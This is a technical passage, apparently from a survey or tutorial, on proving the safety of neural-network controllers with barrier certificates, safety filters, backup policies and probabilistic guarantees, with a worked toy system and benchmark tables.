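FOSSIL gives more information, since each failed round produces a counterexample that the learner can use to make repairs. For ReLU certificates, the test of Ren and colleagues does the same. A sum-of-squares program always stops, unlike FOSSIL's loop. If it has no solution, then, numerical error aside, no certificate exists within the chosen degrees and multipliers. This result is of limited use if the policy had to be replaced with a polynomial, since the approximation error may be the reason no solution exists.

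### Using a method on a controller already in service

Both approaches can train a certificate without changing the controller. Kranzlmüller and colleagues update only the weights of B, and FOSSIL can do the same. If the operator later retrains the policy slightly, the old certificate may still hold, and testing it takes much less computation than training a new one. FOSSIL needs one round of solver queries for this test, and Edwards and colleagues list a verifier-only mode among the features of the tool's two releases. The set-based method needs one evaluation of the loss. If the loss is zero, the old B is a certificate for the new controller, and if it is positive, training can resume from the old weights.

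In practice, the methods differ in how large a policy they can handle. Alavi and colleagues note that SMT solvers scale poorly to deep networks, but dReal handled the 1,000-neuron vehicle controller of Tuncali and colleagues, which had a single hidden layer and two state variables. The thirteen systems provide no comparable result for the set-based method.

### Where the time goes, and which method to try

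Removing the separate verifier saves more time on some problems than on others. In FOSSIL's own tests on an eight-variable safety problem, successful runs took 124 seconds on average, with 32 seconds spent on training and nearly three-quarters of the total on checking. In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, training took 77 seconds and checking took 0.2 seconds for the four-variable system. A loss that needed less training would have shortened that run much more than a faster verifier.

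For a closed loop with polynomial equations and up to about four state variables, a sum-of-squares program is a sensible first attempt. PRoTECT took at most 1.3 seconds on every system of that size that Wooding and colleagues tried, except the three-variable Lyapunov system, which took 17 seconds. The result should then go through an exact check. FOSSIL suits systems with few variables, short formulas and non-polynomial terms, such as the Exponential system, where the first or second candidate usually passes. It is also the better choice when the user needs counterexamples to understand why a proof is failing.

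Set-based training has its clearest advantage on systems with more variables where a simple surface can separate safe from unsafe states, especially if learn-then-check would need repeated retraining on counterexamples. For a trained policy with hundreds of neurons and more than two or three state variables, its bounds should scale better than an SMT formula, provided that the zonotopes are also passed through the policy. This is an extrapolation from how the methods work, since the four-tool comparison did not include such a policy. If the system is small enough for dReal, learn-then-check has the stronger record on trained controllers.

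## Changing the controller so that a proof exists

The methods so far take the controller as given, so their success depends on what training produced. An unsafe controller has no certificate, and a safe one may have none of the form the software can search. In the toy system, for example, no function B = wx + b can be a certificate, whatever the controller does. The initial states lie between two unsafe regions, and a straight line that is positive at −1.2 and 1.2 is also positive everywhere in between.

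A richer B solves that problem, but it doesn't help much when the controller is only just safe. Suppose training had produced u = −1.01x, clipped to ±1. The closed loop is safe, but for every valid certificate x² − c, the Lie derivative on the boundary is between −0.02 and 0. A verifier whose bounds are off by 0.05 can't verify any of these certificates. With the original slope of −2, the Lie derivative of x² − 0.64 on the boundary is −0.32, so the same verifier can prove that it is negative.

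One can either train the controller until a proof exists or keep the learned policy and correct its actions while it runs.

### Training against a failed certificate

One method alternates between reinforcement learning and polynomial optimisation. It first trains a policy with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, using the distance to the unsafe set as the reward. It then replaces the policy with a polynomial and a proven error bound, as described earlier, and searches for a polynomial B that proves safety from the largest possible set of the same shape as the initial set. A controller that is not good enough to be proved safe from the whole initial set can therefore still yield a certificate for a smaller one.

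If that set contains all the initial states, the method stops. Otherwise it changes the coefficients of B as little as possible until B separates the full initial set from the unsafe set. The new B may violate the Lie derivative condition, so the method retrains the policy with a penalty. Whenever |B(x)| < 0.1 and LB(x) ≥ 0, the reward becomes

distance to the unsafe set − min(|LB(x)|, r_max),

where r_max limits the size of the penalty. The failed certificate thus marks a boundary at which the next policy should push the state back.

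For the weak toy policy u = −0.5x and B = x² − 0.64, the Lie derivative at x = 0.8 is +0.64, so training penalises the policy there. For a policy u = −kx, the derivative at that point is 1.28(1 − k), provided the motor is below its limit. The penalty disappears once k exceeds 1, which is also when the closed loop becomes safe. With more state variables, the penalty covers only the states that training visits, so the method has to search for a certificate again after each round.

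In one test on a van der Pol oscillator with two state variables, the initial states formed a disc of radius 1.1. The first controller's certificate covered a disc of radius 0.90 with the same centre. After one round of retraining, the radius was 1.105 and the method stopped. However, the example is easy because the oscillator is safe without any controller, as shown by the final certificate, which also satisfies the Lie derivative condition with the action fixed at zero.

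The same software solved twelve polynomial benchmarks in at most three rounds each. Another system, with twelve state variables, took about 15 hours. These tests rewarded only safety, so they don't show how much performance on another task would suffer. A strict proof would still need the exact check described earlier.

### Training both networks on one loss

*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* uses no reward and trains the controller and B together on the three-part loss for candidate certificates. The velocity in the Lie derivative depends on the controller's weights, so a training step can reduce a violation by moving the boundary or by changing the controller's action. The method trains on a grid of points, 65,536 for a car model with two variables, and simulates no trajectories.

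The controller has one hidden layer of five ReLU neurons. B has one hidden layer of ten neurons with the activation 0.5z + √(0.25z² + 0.0001), a smooth function close to ReLU. The SMT solver iSAT3 checks the three conditions, using piecewise linear bounds on this activation and its derivative. If the check fails, the method raises the margins in the loss and trains further. For the car, the first candidate was trained without margins and failed the check. Adding a margin of 0.01 on the Lie derivative was enough for it to pass.

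A larger margin does not always help, because where the state moves fast, the Lie derivative can be far below zero even though the motion is almost parallel to the boundary. A small error in the gradient of B can then change the sign of the Lie derivative. The 2021 paper therefore adds a penalty on the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the velocity, which is the Lie derivative divided by the product of their lengths. Making this cosine clearly negative keeps small errors in the gradient from changing the sign.

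| System | State variables | Training, seconds (average of five runs) | Verification, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a path | 2 | 26 | 8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 219 | 15 |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 219 | 5 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 766 | 1,345 |
| Academic example | 3 | 891 | 6,071 |

Verification took seconds with two variables and up to 1.7 hours with three. The alternating method solved all twelve benchmarks in the comparison, while this one solved eight within 10,000 seconds each and failed on the four with more than five variables. On the eight that both solved, the alternating method averaged 92 seconds and this one averaged 323.

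Training only for safety can produce a poor controller. The car has the same initial and unsafe sets as the vehicle of Tuncali and colleagues. Its verified controller kept it within five units of the path but left it far from the path. The toy system shows how this happens. With B = x² − 0.64, the thirteen sample points and a margin of 0.1, the policy u = −1.08x has zero loss even though it takes 20 time units to bring the state from 0.5 to 0.1. The original policy takes 1.6.

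Raising the margin on unsafe states to 0.8 brought the car closer to the path, but it still settled more than 0.5 away. Two further loss terms, one penalising motion at the target state and the other penalising near-standstill anywhere else, solved the problem in simulation. After some tuning, the controller performed about as well as a classical linear one. iSAT3 checks only the barrier conditions, so the proof doesn't cover convergence to the path.

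### Starting from a controller that works

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) first train a controller for its task by ordinary reinforcement learning and then try to certify it with NBCRL, the sum-of-squares tool mentioned earlier. If certification succeeds, the controller is used unchanged and loses no reward. If it fails, they use the failed certificate to add a penalty to the reward, as in the alternating method, and continue training from a policy that already performs well.

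The result then depends on the size of the penalty relative to the task reward. Too small a penalty may leave violations that increase reward, while too large a penalty may reduce the reward earned at states where the proof needed no change. The failed certificate may also misdirect training, because its boundary may be in a place that a better certificate would not need to protect.

With all three methods, as in the docking study, the proof applies only to the final controller. Earlier versions may be unsafe, so training has to take place in a simulator.

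### Correcting actions with a control barrier function

A safety filter needs a model of the machine, usually one of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the action enters linearly. Let U be the set of actions that the motors can produce. A function B that is positive on every unsafe state is a control barrier function if, for every state with B(x) ≤ 0, some action u in U satisfies

∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −aB(x),

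where a is a positive constant. The left side is the Lie derivative of B under the action u. Deep inside the safe region, −aB(x) is large, so the state may move quickly towards the boundary. At the boundary the right side is zero, and B may not increase. If every action satisfies the inequality and B starts at a negative value b₀, then B is at most b₀e⁻ᵃᵗ after time t, so it never reaches zero.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, state this definition with the opposite sign and a more general right-hand side. They also give the standard filter, which finds the permitted action closest to the one that the policy proposes:

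minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² over u in U,

subject to ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −aB(x).

The state is known when the filter runs, so the constraint is linear in u. If each action has fixed upper and lower limits, the filter's problem is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve quickly.

In the toy system with B = x² − 0.64 and a = 1, the constraint at a positive x is u ≤ (0.64 − 3x²)/(2x). The feeble policy u = −0.5x satisfies it up to x ≈ 0.57. At x = 0.7 the policy outputs −0.35, and the filter replaces this with −0.59. A state that starts at 0.5 drifts towards 0.8 and stays near it, with the motor at about 80% of full force. The system is safe but still fails if its task is to bring the state to zero.

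The program must also have a solution whenever the filter needs one, and this requires a proof before use. If the i-th action lies between −mᵢ and mᵢ, the action that lowers B fastest pushes every motor to one of its limits. One therefore has to prove that

∇B(x) · f(x) − Σ mᵢ |(∇B(x) · g(x))ᵢ| ≤ −aB(x) for every x with B(x) ≤ 0.

For B = x² − 0.64 and a = 1, the motor can supply the force the filter needs throughout the region. For B = x² − 1.21, it can't do so at x = 1.1, where the filter would need a force of 1.1 and the motor can supply only 1.

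The learned policy doesn't appear in this condition. The proof is therefore no harder for a policy with a million neurons than for one with ten, and it remains valid after retraining. But the proof still requires finding a region that the motors can keep the system inside, which becomes difficult when there are many state variables.

The filter must also recompute the action often enough. Suppose it computes the action −0.59 at x = 0.7 and the motor holds that action for two time units. The state then reaches 1.38, which is unsafe, even though the action satisfied the inequality at x = 0.7.

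### A backup policy in place of an explicit region

Yun and colleagues avoid searching for a large safe region by building on an earlier idea, the backup control barrier function. This approach requires a small base set, a base controller that provably keeps the state inside it, and a backup policy that steers the state towards the set from outside. The safe region consists of all states from which the backup policy reaches the base set within a time T without entering an unsafe state. The system can always stay in this region by following the backup policy and then the base controller.

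Let S(x) ≤ 0 describe the permitted states and G(x) ≤ 0 the base set, and let φ(x, t) be the state that the backup policy reaches from x after time t. In the present sign convention, the barrier function is the larger of

- the highest value of S(φ(x, t)) for t between 0 and T;
- G(φ(x, T)).

The software can use this function without anyone writing it out or verifying it over a grid. At each decision, it simulates the backup policy from the current state and calculates how a small change in that state would affect the simulated path. This gives one linear constraint on the action for each safety limit at each simulated time point. Inside the region, the backup policy's action satisfies all the constraints, so the quadratic program always has a solution.

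The size of the region depends on the backup policy. In the toy system, let the base set be |x| ≤ 0.1 and T = 3. A backup that pushes towards zero at full force reaches the base set from any state with |x| ≤ 0.955, which is close to the limit of 1. The gentle backup u = −1.1x reaches it only from |x| ≤ 0.135.

Yun and colleagues train the backup policy by reinforcement learning. The reward is βᴺ, with β between 0 and 1, if the policy reaches the base set safely in N steps, and zero if it fails. They then train the policy for the actual task, with the quadratic program that corrects its actions as the last layer. This layer is differentiable, so training takes the corrections into account. Only the base set and its linear controller need a proof in advance.

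They tested the method on two tasks in which no safe controller can follow the given path exactly. In the first, a vehicle with three state variables must stay within 1.8 m of the centre while following a path that swings 2.5 m to either side. In the second, a drone with ten state variables is meant to follow a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above the permitted ceiling. They ran each method for 1,000 episodes with each of ten random seeds.

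| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error, m | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error, m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty in the reward | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| High penalty in the reward | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| Explicit control barrier function | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| Switching to a backup | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
| Filter with a hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
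| Filter with a learned backup | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

The learned backup explains much of the improvement. Close to the ceiling, it could recover from 69% of the tested drone states, compared with 36% for the hand-designed one. The larger region lets the task policy fly closer to the limit. The high-penalty policies also passed all 10,000 vehicle episodes, but they have no guarantee.

The guarantee assumes an exact deterministic model, an initial state inside the backup region, and frequent enough decisions. The main theorem also assumes that the constraints hold at every moment of the simulated backup path, but the software imposes them only at finitely many points. A strict proof therefore needs bounds on what can happen between those points. All the tests were in simulation.

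### A wrapper that guarantees arrival

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) also combines a learned policy with a trusted one, but its guarantee concerns liveness. Its CALF-Wrapper needs a fallback policy that provably reaches a goal and stays there. At each step, the wrapper selects either the fallback or the learned policy, without modifying them.

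The wrapper chooses between the learned policy and the fallback using the learned policy's critic, a network that estimates future reward. It keeps a record value, initially the critic's estimate for the first state. If the current estimate exceeds the record by at least ν, the wrapper uses the learned policy and updates the record. Otherwise, at step t, it uses the learned policy with probability pλᵗ and the fallback with probability 1 − pλᵗ, where p is at most 1 and λ is below 1. By default, it always uses the fallback inside the goal.

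The proof bounds how often the learned policy acts. If the critic's estimates never exceed V and the record starts at v₀, the record can rise at most (V − v₀)/ν times. The learned policy is chosen at random at most p/(1 − λ) times in expectation. So it almost surely acts only finitely often, and after its last action the fallback takes the system to the goal. If the fallback reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε, the combined controller does too.

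The wrapper runs without a model of the machine, but the fallback must work from every state. The clipped toy policy doesn't meet this requirement. In the version with steps of 0.1, four steps of full force in the wrong direction take the state from 0.5 to 1.196, and from there no permitted action can bring it back. The theorem also doesn't rule out unsafe states along the way, so a system with obstacles would need a separate filter.

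The basic theorem also gives no deadline for reaching the goal. With p = 1 and λ = 0.999, the random rule still has a 37% probability of selecting the learned policy after 1,000 steps, so the theorem guarantees little about an episode of that length. A second theorem bounds the probability of reaching the goal by a given time, under stronger assumptions about the fallback and the critic. Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper in simulation on a pendulum, a pole on a cart, an underwater vehicle and a treasure-collecting robot. They report that it can perform well while reaching the goal at the highest rate their tests could record.

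### Compared with certifying an untouched controller

If the software finds a certificate for the original controller, the controller keeps its reward and needs no extra computation during use. Certification is therefore worth trying first, particularly if the controller took a long time to train. If the search fails and a simulation reaches the unsafe set, the controller or its actions must change.

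Retraining also adds no computation during use, since the machine runs only the final network. How much reward the controller loses depends on the training objective, and one trained only for safety may lose a lot, as happened with the car. A filter changes actions only where its constraint requires it, but those changes can still worsen task performance. In the drone experiment, adding the filter to a finished policy kept every episode safe, but tracking errors were 41 to 45% higher than with a policy trained with the filter.

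Training with the filter makes the policy depend on it. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from such a policy, no episode was safe. The quadratic program and the backup simulation must therefore work correctly and on time at every decision. They took 0.34 milliseconds per decision for the vehicle and 0.62 for the drone on a data-centre graphics card, and a drone's own computer might be slower. Increasing the number of constraints for the drone from 110 to 312 raised the time to 0.82 milliseconds. Training took about 4.6 hours for the vehicle and 13.4 for the drone.

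A filter can also protect the machine during training, which neither retraining nor a certificate for the finished controller can do. Its guarantee holds for any task policy, even an untrained one, as long as random exploration is added to the action before the filter corrects it. This protection does not cover training the backup policy, which learns partly from attempts that end in failure and so should still be trained in a simulator.

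## Probabilistic guarantees for noisy or unknown systems

Apart from allowing bounded disturbances, the proofs so far assume that the state and the action determine exactly what happens next, and nearly all of them need equations of motion. But wind gusts and wheel slip affect real machines, and some machines have no usable equations. Probabilistic guarantees are still possible for these systems.

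These results involve two easily confused kinds of probability. "From any initial state, the chance of failure is at most 1%" describes randomness in the system. "With 99% confidence" accounts for the chance that an unlucky batch of trials led to a wrong conclusion. A proof for a random system with a known model uses no trials, so it needs no confidence level. When the system's equations are unknown, any conclusion drawn from sampled trials needs one, even if the system has no randomness.

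### A certificate whose expected value cannot rise

Suppose the next state is F(x, w), where w is noise drawn afresh at each step from a known distribution. A supermartingale certificate is a function V such that

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state x;
- V(x) ≥ 100 for every unsafe state x;
- E[V(F(x, w))] ≤ V(x) for every state x with V(x) < 100.

E is the average over the noise. The function B = V − 1 follows the sign convention used here. A supermartingale is a sequence of random values whose expected next value is never above its present one.

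These conditions limit the chance of ever failing to 1%. To prove this, follow V along a random trajectory and freeze its value as soon as it reaches 100 or more. Call the result after t steps Yₜ. Its expected value never rises, because of the last condition before freezing and because nothing changes afterwards. So E[Yₜ] is at most V(x₀), which is at most 1. Since Yₜ is never negative, and is at least 100 on every trajectory that has reached the threshold,

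100 × P(V has reached 100 by step t) ≤ E[Yₜ] ≤ 1.

The probability is therefore at most 1% for every t. A trajectory must reach the threshold to enter the unsafe set, so the probability that it ever enters is also at most 1%. The proof needs V to be non-negative because large negative values on some trajectories could otherwise offset values above 100 on many others. Proving safety with probability at least p requires a threshold of 1/(1 − p) instead of 100. The method cannot prove safety with probability 1, because the threshold would be infinite.

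Suppose that the motor in the toy system with steps of 0.1 cuts out at random in a tenth of the steps. Ten cut-outs in a row carry the state from 0.5 to 1.30, so failure is possible and no ordinary barrier certificate exists. But V = (2x)¹⁰ is a supermartingale certificate. It is at most 1 on the initial states, far above 100 on the unsafe ones, and below 100 only for |x| < 0.793. At x = 0.8, just outside that range, V is 110. The next state is 0.78 with probability 0.9 and 0.88 with probability 0.1, so the expected next value of V is about 105. Closer to zero, the expected value falls by a larger proportion. From any initial state, the probability that the system ever fails is therefore at most 1%.

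The disturbance in this example fades as the state approaches zero. If gusts had at least a one-in-a-million chance of pushing the machine into the unsafe set in every hundred steps, no matter what state the machine was in, it would be certain to fail eventually, so no certificate could prove a positive probability of safety over unlimited time.

One way round this is to prove only that the system reaches a target before it fails. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) requires the expected value of V to fall by at least some ε > 0 at every step until the state reaches the target or V reaches the threshold. As in the docking task, V cannot keep falling for ever, so one of these must happen. The probability that V reaches the threshold first is at most 1 − p. Gusts after the system reaches the target do not affect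 this guarantee.

### Bounding the expected value

*A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) surveys a counterexample-guided loop that learns V as a neural network. The output neuron computes ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, so V is non-negative without any training. The learner estimates expected values by averaging over sampled noise. The verifier needs a guaranteed bound on these values but cannot get one directly from an SMT solver, because no general formula is known for the expected value of a neural network.

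The verifier divides the possible noise values into cells. In each cell, it uses interval arithmetic to find an upper bound on V at the next state. It then multiplies each bound by the probability of the cell and adds the results to get an upper bound on the expected value of V at the next state.

Suppose the next state is 0.7 + w, with w uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and V = x². The true expected value is 0.493. With two cells, the upper bounds on V are 0.49 and 0.64, and their average is 0.565. Four cells give 0.529 and twenty give 0.500. The average is never below the true value, and it approaches that value as the cells shrink. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of noise components.

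This calculation covers one state. To cover all of them, the verifier uses a Lipschitz grid check like the one described earlier. If every state lies within τ of a grid point, it requires the expected value to fall by more than τK at each grid point where the condition applies, with

K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants for V, the equations of motion and the policy. Moving the present state by τ changes V at that state by at most L_V τ. It also changes the action by at most L_π τ, the next state by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and V at the next state by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1)τ. Kτ is the sum of the two bounds on the change in V. The loss penalizes networks with large Lipschitz constants so that the verifier can use a coarser grid.

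### The probabilities verified so far

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. The policy and V each had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons, and each run was limited to three hours. In the main experiment, they trained the policy with 100 iterations of PPO, and the loop then adjusted it along with V. For comparison, they extended an earlier method that proves the system reaches the target and accounts for the unsafe states only afterwards.

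They also trained policies for only 20 iterations to test whether the loop could repair poorly trained ones. The percentages are the highest probabilities of safely reaching the target that each method verified.

| Task | Earlier method, extended | Main experiment | Poor policy, kept fixed | Poor policy, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 83.4% | 93.3% | failed | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | failed | failed |
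| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% | failed | 80.9% |

The loop found no certificate for any of the three fixed policies. This is discouraging for certifying finished controllers, but the policies had little training and may have been unsafe. The experiments did not test a fully trained fixed policy. On the two-variable system, the poor policy ended with a higher verified probability than the better one, so a difference of a few points probably means little.

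A verified 93.3% still allows failure in one run out of fifteen. The true failure rate may be much lower, but proving a lower rate requires a steeper V. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, point out that V must rise from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − p) between the initial and the unsafe states, so its Lipschitz constant is at least

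(1/(1 − p) − 1)/D,

where D is the distance between the two sets. In the toy system D is 0.7. For p = 99% the constant must be at least 141, and for p = 99.9999% at least 1.4 million. A grid check would then need an enormous number of points.

Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V. It has to rise only from 0 to ln(1/(1 − p)), which reduces the two minimum slopes to 6.6 and 19.7. For (2x)¹⁰ the effect is easy to see. Its slope at x = 0.8 is 1,374, while the slope of its logarithm between 0.5 and 0.8 never exceeds 20. Writing W for ln V, the condition on the expected value becomes

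ln E[exp(W(F(x, w)))] ≤ W(x) − ε.

This is stricter than requiring the expected value of W to fall by ε, because the exponential gives more weight to bad outcomes. Badings and colleagues find that the benefit of the gentler slope outweighs this disadvantage. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants and refine the grid only where a finer one could help. With these changes, they verify probabilities as high as 99.9999%, again with a learner that can adjust the policy.

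*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) and *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) extend such certificates to omega-regular properties, which describe runs that never end, such as returning to a charging station again and again. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) deals with policies assembled from parts, and *VeRecycle* (2025) deals with reclaiming guarantees after a system changes. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) connects the certificates to reinforcement learning value functions, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers checks during operation.

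### What a thousand clean trials show

Supermartingale certificates require a model of the system and its noise. Without a model, one can still record trajectories of the closed loop. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) draw initial states at random, record a T-step trajectory from each and check a candidate certificate B along it.

The conditions on initial and unsafe states involve only B, so checking them requires no trials. Rickard and colleagues check them at a dense set of points, so a strict guarantee would need the bounding methods described earlier. Along each trajectory, B may rise at each step, but only by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on the initial states and its lowest value on the unsafe ones. This keeps B below its value at any unsafe state for T steps, and the guarantee covers only those steps. For example,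 if B = x² − 0.64 and T = 100, the gap is 1.19, so B may rise by just under 0.0119 per step.

Suppose someone fixes B before collecting any trials, and B then passes 1,000 independent ones. Let v be the unknown probability that a new trial violates the condition. The probability of passing all 1,000 is (1 − v)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 0.01 when

v = 1 − 0.01^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0046.

If v were larger than 0.46%, B would have had less than a 1% chance of passing. We can therefore say with 99% confidence that v is at most 0.46%. The confidence describes the procedure, which would pass a certificate with a higher violation probability in fewer than 1 in 100 batches of trials.

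With the number of trials fixed, raising the confidence from 99% to 99.999% increases the bound on the violation probability v only from 0.46% to 1.14%. Establishing a smaller bound takes many more trials, because the number needed grows in proportion to 1/v. Showing with 99% confidence that v is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million trials without a violation.

The calculation does not depend on how B was found, as long as the trials were not used to choose it. For black-box systems, Wang and colleagues recommend learning a safety function by reinforcement learning. The learned function is only a candidate, but fresh trials can test it in the same way.

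### When the same trials shaped the certificate

The argument fails if B is tested on the same trials it was fitted to. Suppose a learner tries 1,000 candidates, each with a violation probability of 0.5%. A single candidate passes 1,000 trials with probability 0.7%, so on average about seven of the thousand will pass. The learner returns one of these, but its clean record is weak evidence that its violation probability is low, because the learner selected it for that record. The problem is worse for a neural network, which has infinitely many possible parameter settings.

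One solution is to set some trials aside for the final test. The scenario approach instead uses all the trials for training and corrects the bound. Suppose the learner would have produced exactly the same B from only k of the N trials. These k trials form what Rickard and colleagues call a compression set. The other N − k had no influence on B, so they resemble fresh tests, but we learned which trials mattered only after seeing all of them. There are N!/(k!(N − k)!) possible choices of k trials. If k is fixed in advance, adding up the chance of being misled over all these choices gives a valid bound v from

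N!/(k!(N − k)!) × (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = 0.01.

With N = 1,000 and k = 5, v is 3.4%, compared with 0.46% for a certificate fixed in advance. Rickard and colleagues use a sharper formula that also accounts for k being known only after training.

The training algorithm builds the compression set as it runs. It adds a trial to the set only if the trial's loss is at least as high as any in the set and its gradient conflicts with the current direction of training. If the final loss is still positive, the algorithm discards the trials in the set and trains again on the rest. Discarded trials still count towards k, so the bound is weak when the problem is hard.

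On a system with two state variables, with 1,000 trials and 99.999% confidence, fitting a safety certificate gave an average bound of 4.4% on the failure rate and took about two hours. Checking directly whether each trajectory was safe gave a bound of 1.1% in 6 seconds. Someone who wants only a failure rate therefore has no reason to fit a certificate. Rickard and colleagues want one because they hope to use it later in designing controllers.

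They also enlarged the unsafe set until about 1.3% of trajectories entered it. No ordinary barrier certificate can exist for such a system, but their method still produced a probabilistic one. The certificate gave a bound of 38.7%, while counting the failures directly gave a bound of 3.8%.

### Two guarantees for a DC motor

Rickard and colleagues compared their method with one published in 2023 by Nejati, Lavaei and colleagues that combines samples with Lipschitz constants. They tested both methods on a DC motor with two state variables, with a target confidence of 99%.

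| | Lipschitz-based method | Rickard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 257,149 | 1,000 |
| Computing time | 748.5 s | 0.9 s |
| Conclusion, with 99% confidence | every trajectory is safe | at most 1% of new trajectories violate the certificate |

The scenario bound needs far fewer samples, but the two methods don't guarantee the same thing. The Lipschitz-based method rules out failure from every initial state within the time limit, unless the samples were misleading, while the scenario bound allows failure in up to 1% of new trajectories. The sample counts also aren't directly comparable, because a sample is a single step (a state and its successor) in the Lipschitz-based method and a whole trajectory in the scenario bound. Each trajectory in the two-variable test above contains 100 steps.

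The stronger conclusion also requires more information. The user must supply Lipschitz constants and know something about how the samples are distributed. The samples must also lie close to every state, so the number needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a system with four state variables, Rickard and colleagues calculate that even 10¹⁹ samples would give the Lipschitz-based method no useful confidence. Their own method gave a bound of 2.04% with 99.999% confidence from 1,000 trajectories.

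A scenario bound averages over the initial states, so it can be correct even when the controller always fails from some of them. In the toy system with the initial set |x| ≤ 1.001, the controller fails from about 0.1% of the initial states. A bound of 0.46% on the violation probability would be correct, but a machine that always starts at 1.001 would fail every time. A supermartingale certificate avoids this problem because its failure bound holds for each initial state separately.

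If the unknown system is also noisy, the scenario bound still holds, but v is now averaged over the noise as well as the initial states. The confidence level remains separate from v.

### Policies from deep reinforcement learning

Scenario bounds do not depend on the size of the policy, so they suit large networks in complicated simulators. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) applies them to PPO policies for two standard tasks, Ant (a four-legged walking robot) and CartPole (a pole balanced on a cart). The policies receive images. A second network, a variational autoencoder, compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the barrier functions are linear in those numbers.

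Prashant and Easwaran fit two barriers to 1,000 trajectories, one enclosing a cautious estimate of the safe region and the other a generous one. Further training focuses on initial states that lead into the region between the two barriers. The table gives their lower and upper bounds on the probability of violating the safety constraints, at a nominal confidence of 99.9%, and the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

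| Training | Ant: bounds | Ant: reward | CartPole: bounds | CartPole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial PPO | 11–41% | 0.62 | 21–48% | 0.80 |
| More PPO | 20–45% | 0.81 | 21–43% | 0.91 |
| More PPO, between the barriers | 9–18% | 0.94 | 10–15% | 0.96 |

The targeted training improved both safety and reward. But the best upper bounds still allow a violation in roughly one out of every six or seven runs, which is far too many for a machine that could hurt someone.

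The bounds may also be too optimistic. Prashant and Easwaran compute them with a simpler formula that they derive from an established theorem, which accounts for the number of fitted parameters and discarded trials. Even in a simple case, with two parameters and no violations in 1,000 trials, the theorem gives a bound of 0.92% while the formula gives 0.47%. The formula also omits the factor that the theorem includes to account for choosing which trials to discard.

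The results also assume that trajectories during deployment follow the same distribution as those in the trials. A safer way to estimate a finished policy's failure rate is to freeze its weights, run new trials from realistic starting states and count the failures. This method requires neither an autoencoder nor a fitted barrier.

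## What the proof covers once the controller is in use

A barrier certificate is a proof about a set of equations. It applies to a real machine only as far as the equations describe how the machine behaves, and the machine or its surroundings may change over months of use.

### What the certificate assumes

The equations of motion may be wrong from the start or become wrong through wear. For the toy system, the proof with B = x² − 0.64 relies on a motor that can push with a force of 1. If the motor weakens to 75% of that, the velocity at x = 0.8 is +0.05 instead of −0.2, and B is no longer a certificate. (The system happens to stay safe, because the weaker motor can still pull back any state below 0.75, but the old proof doesn't establish that.)

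A proof that allows for disturbances assumes a limit on their size. Suppose the designers allowed for outside forces of up to 0.1, and a gust of 0.6 arrives when the state is at 0.5. The gust drives the state past 1 within about 1.8 time units, and the motor then can't bring it back, even after the gust ends.

The proof assumes that the policy acts on the true state, but in use it acts on a measurement. If the state is 0.8 and the sensor reads 0.3, the policy applies a force of 0.6, but a force of 0.8 is needed just to hold the state still.

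People define which states are unsafe, and the proof doesn't cover an obstacle they left out. If a new obstacle makes every state above 0.7 unsafe, B = x² − 0.64 no longer separates the safe states from the unsafe ones, because it is about −0.15 just above 0.7 and would need to be positive there.

A discrete-time proof covers only the states at the time steps. A vehicle travelling at up to 20 m/s moves as much as 2 metres in a step of 0.1 seconds, so it could hit a narrow post between steps even though its position at every step is safe. Each point on its path is within 1 metre of its position at some step, so proving safety with the unsafe set enlarged by 1 metre also rules out collisions between steps. A continuous-time proof covers every instant, but it assumes that the policy also updates its action at every instant, whereas a digital controller holds each action until the next step.

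Most of the proofs also treat the policy as a function of real numbers, but the controller computes in floating point. In single precision, each operation has a relative rounding error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. These errors are harmless unless the proof leaves almost no slack. The docking certificates of Mandal and colleagues had to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, which is about the size of one rounding error in a number near 1. The true decrease may have been larger, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Engineers often compress networks to 8-bit weights to fit them onto small processors. This causes much larger errors, so it is better to verify the compressed network.

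### A margin for model error

Suppose the true velocity is f(x) + e(x), where f is the closed-loop velocity in the model and the error e never has a length above d. The true rate of change of B is then

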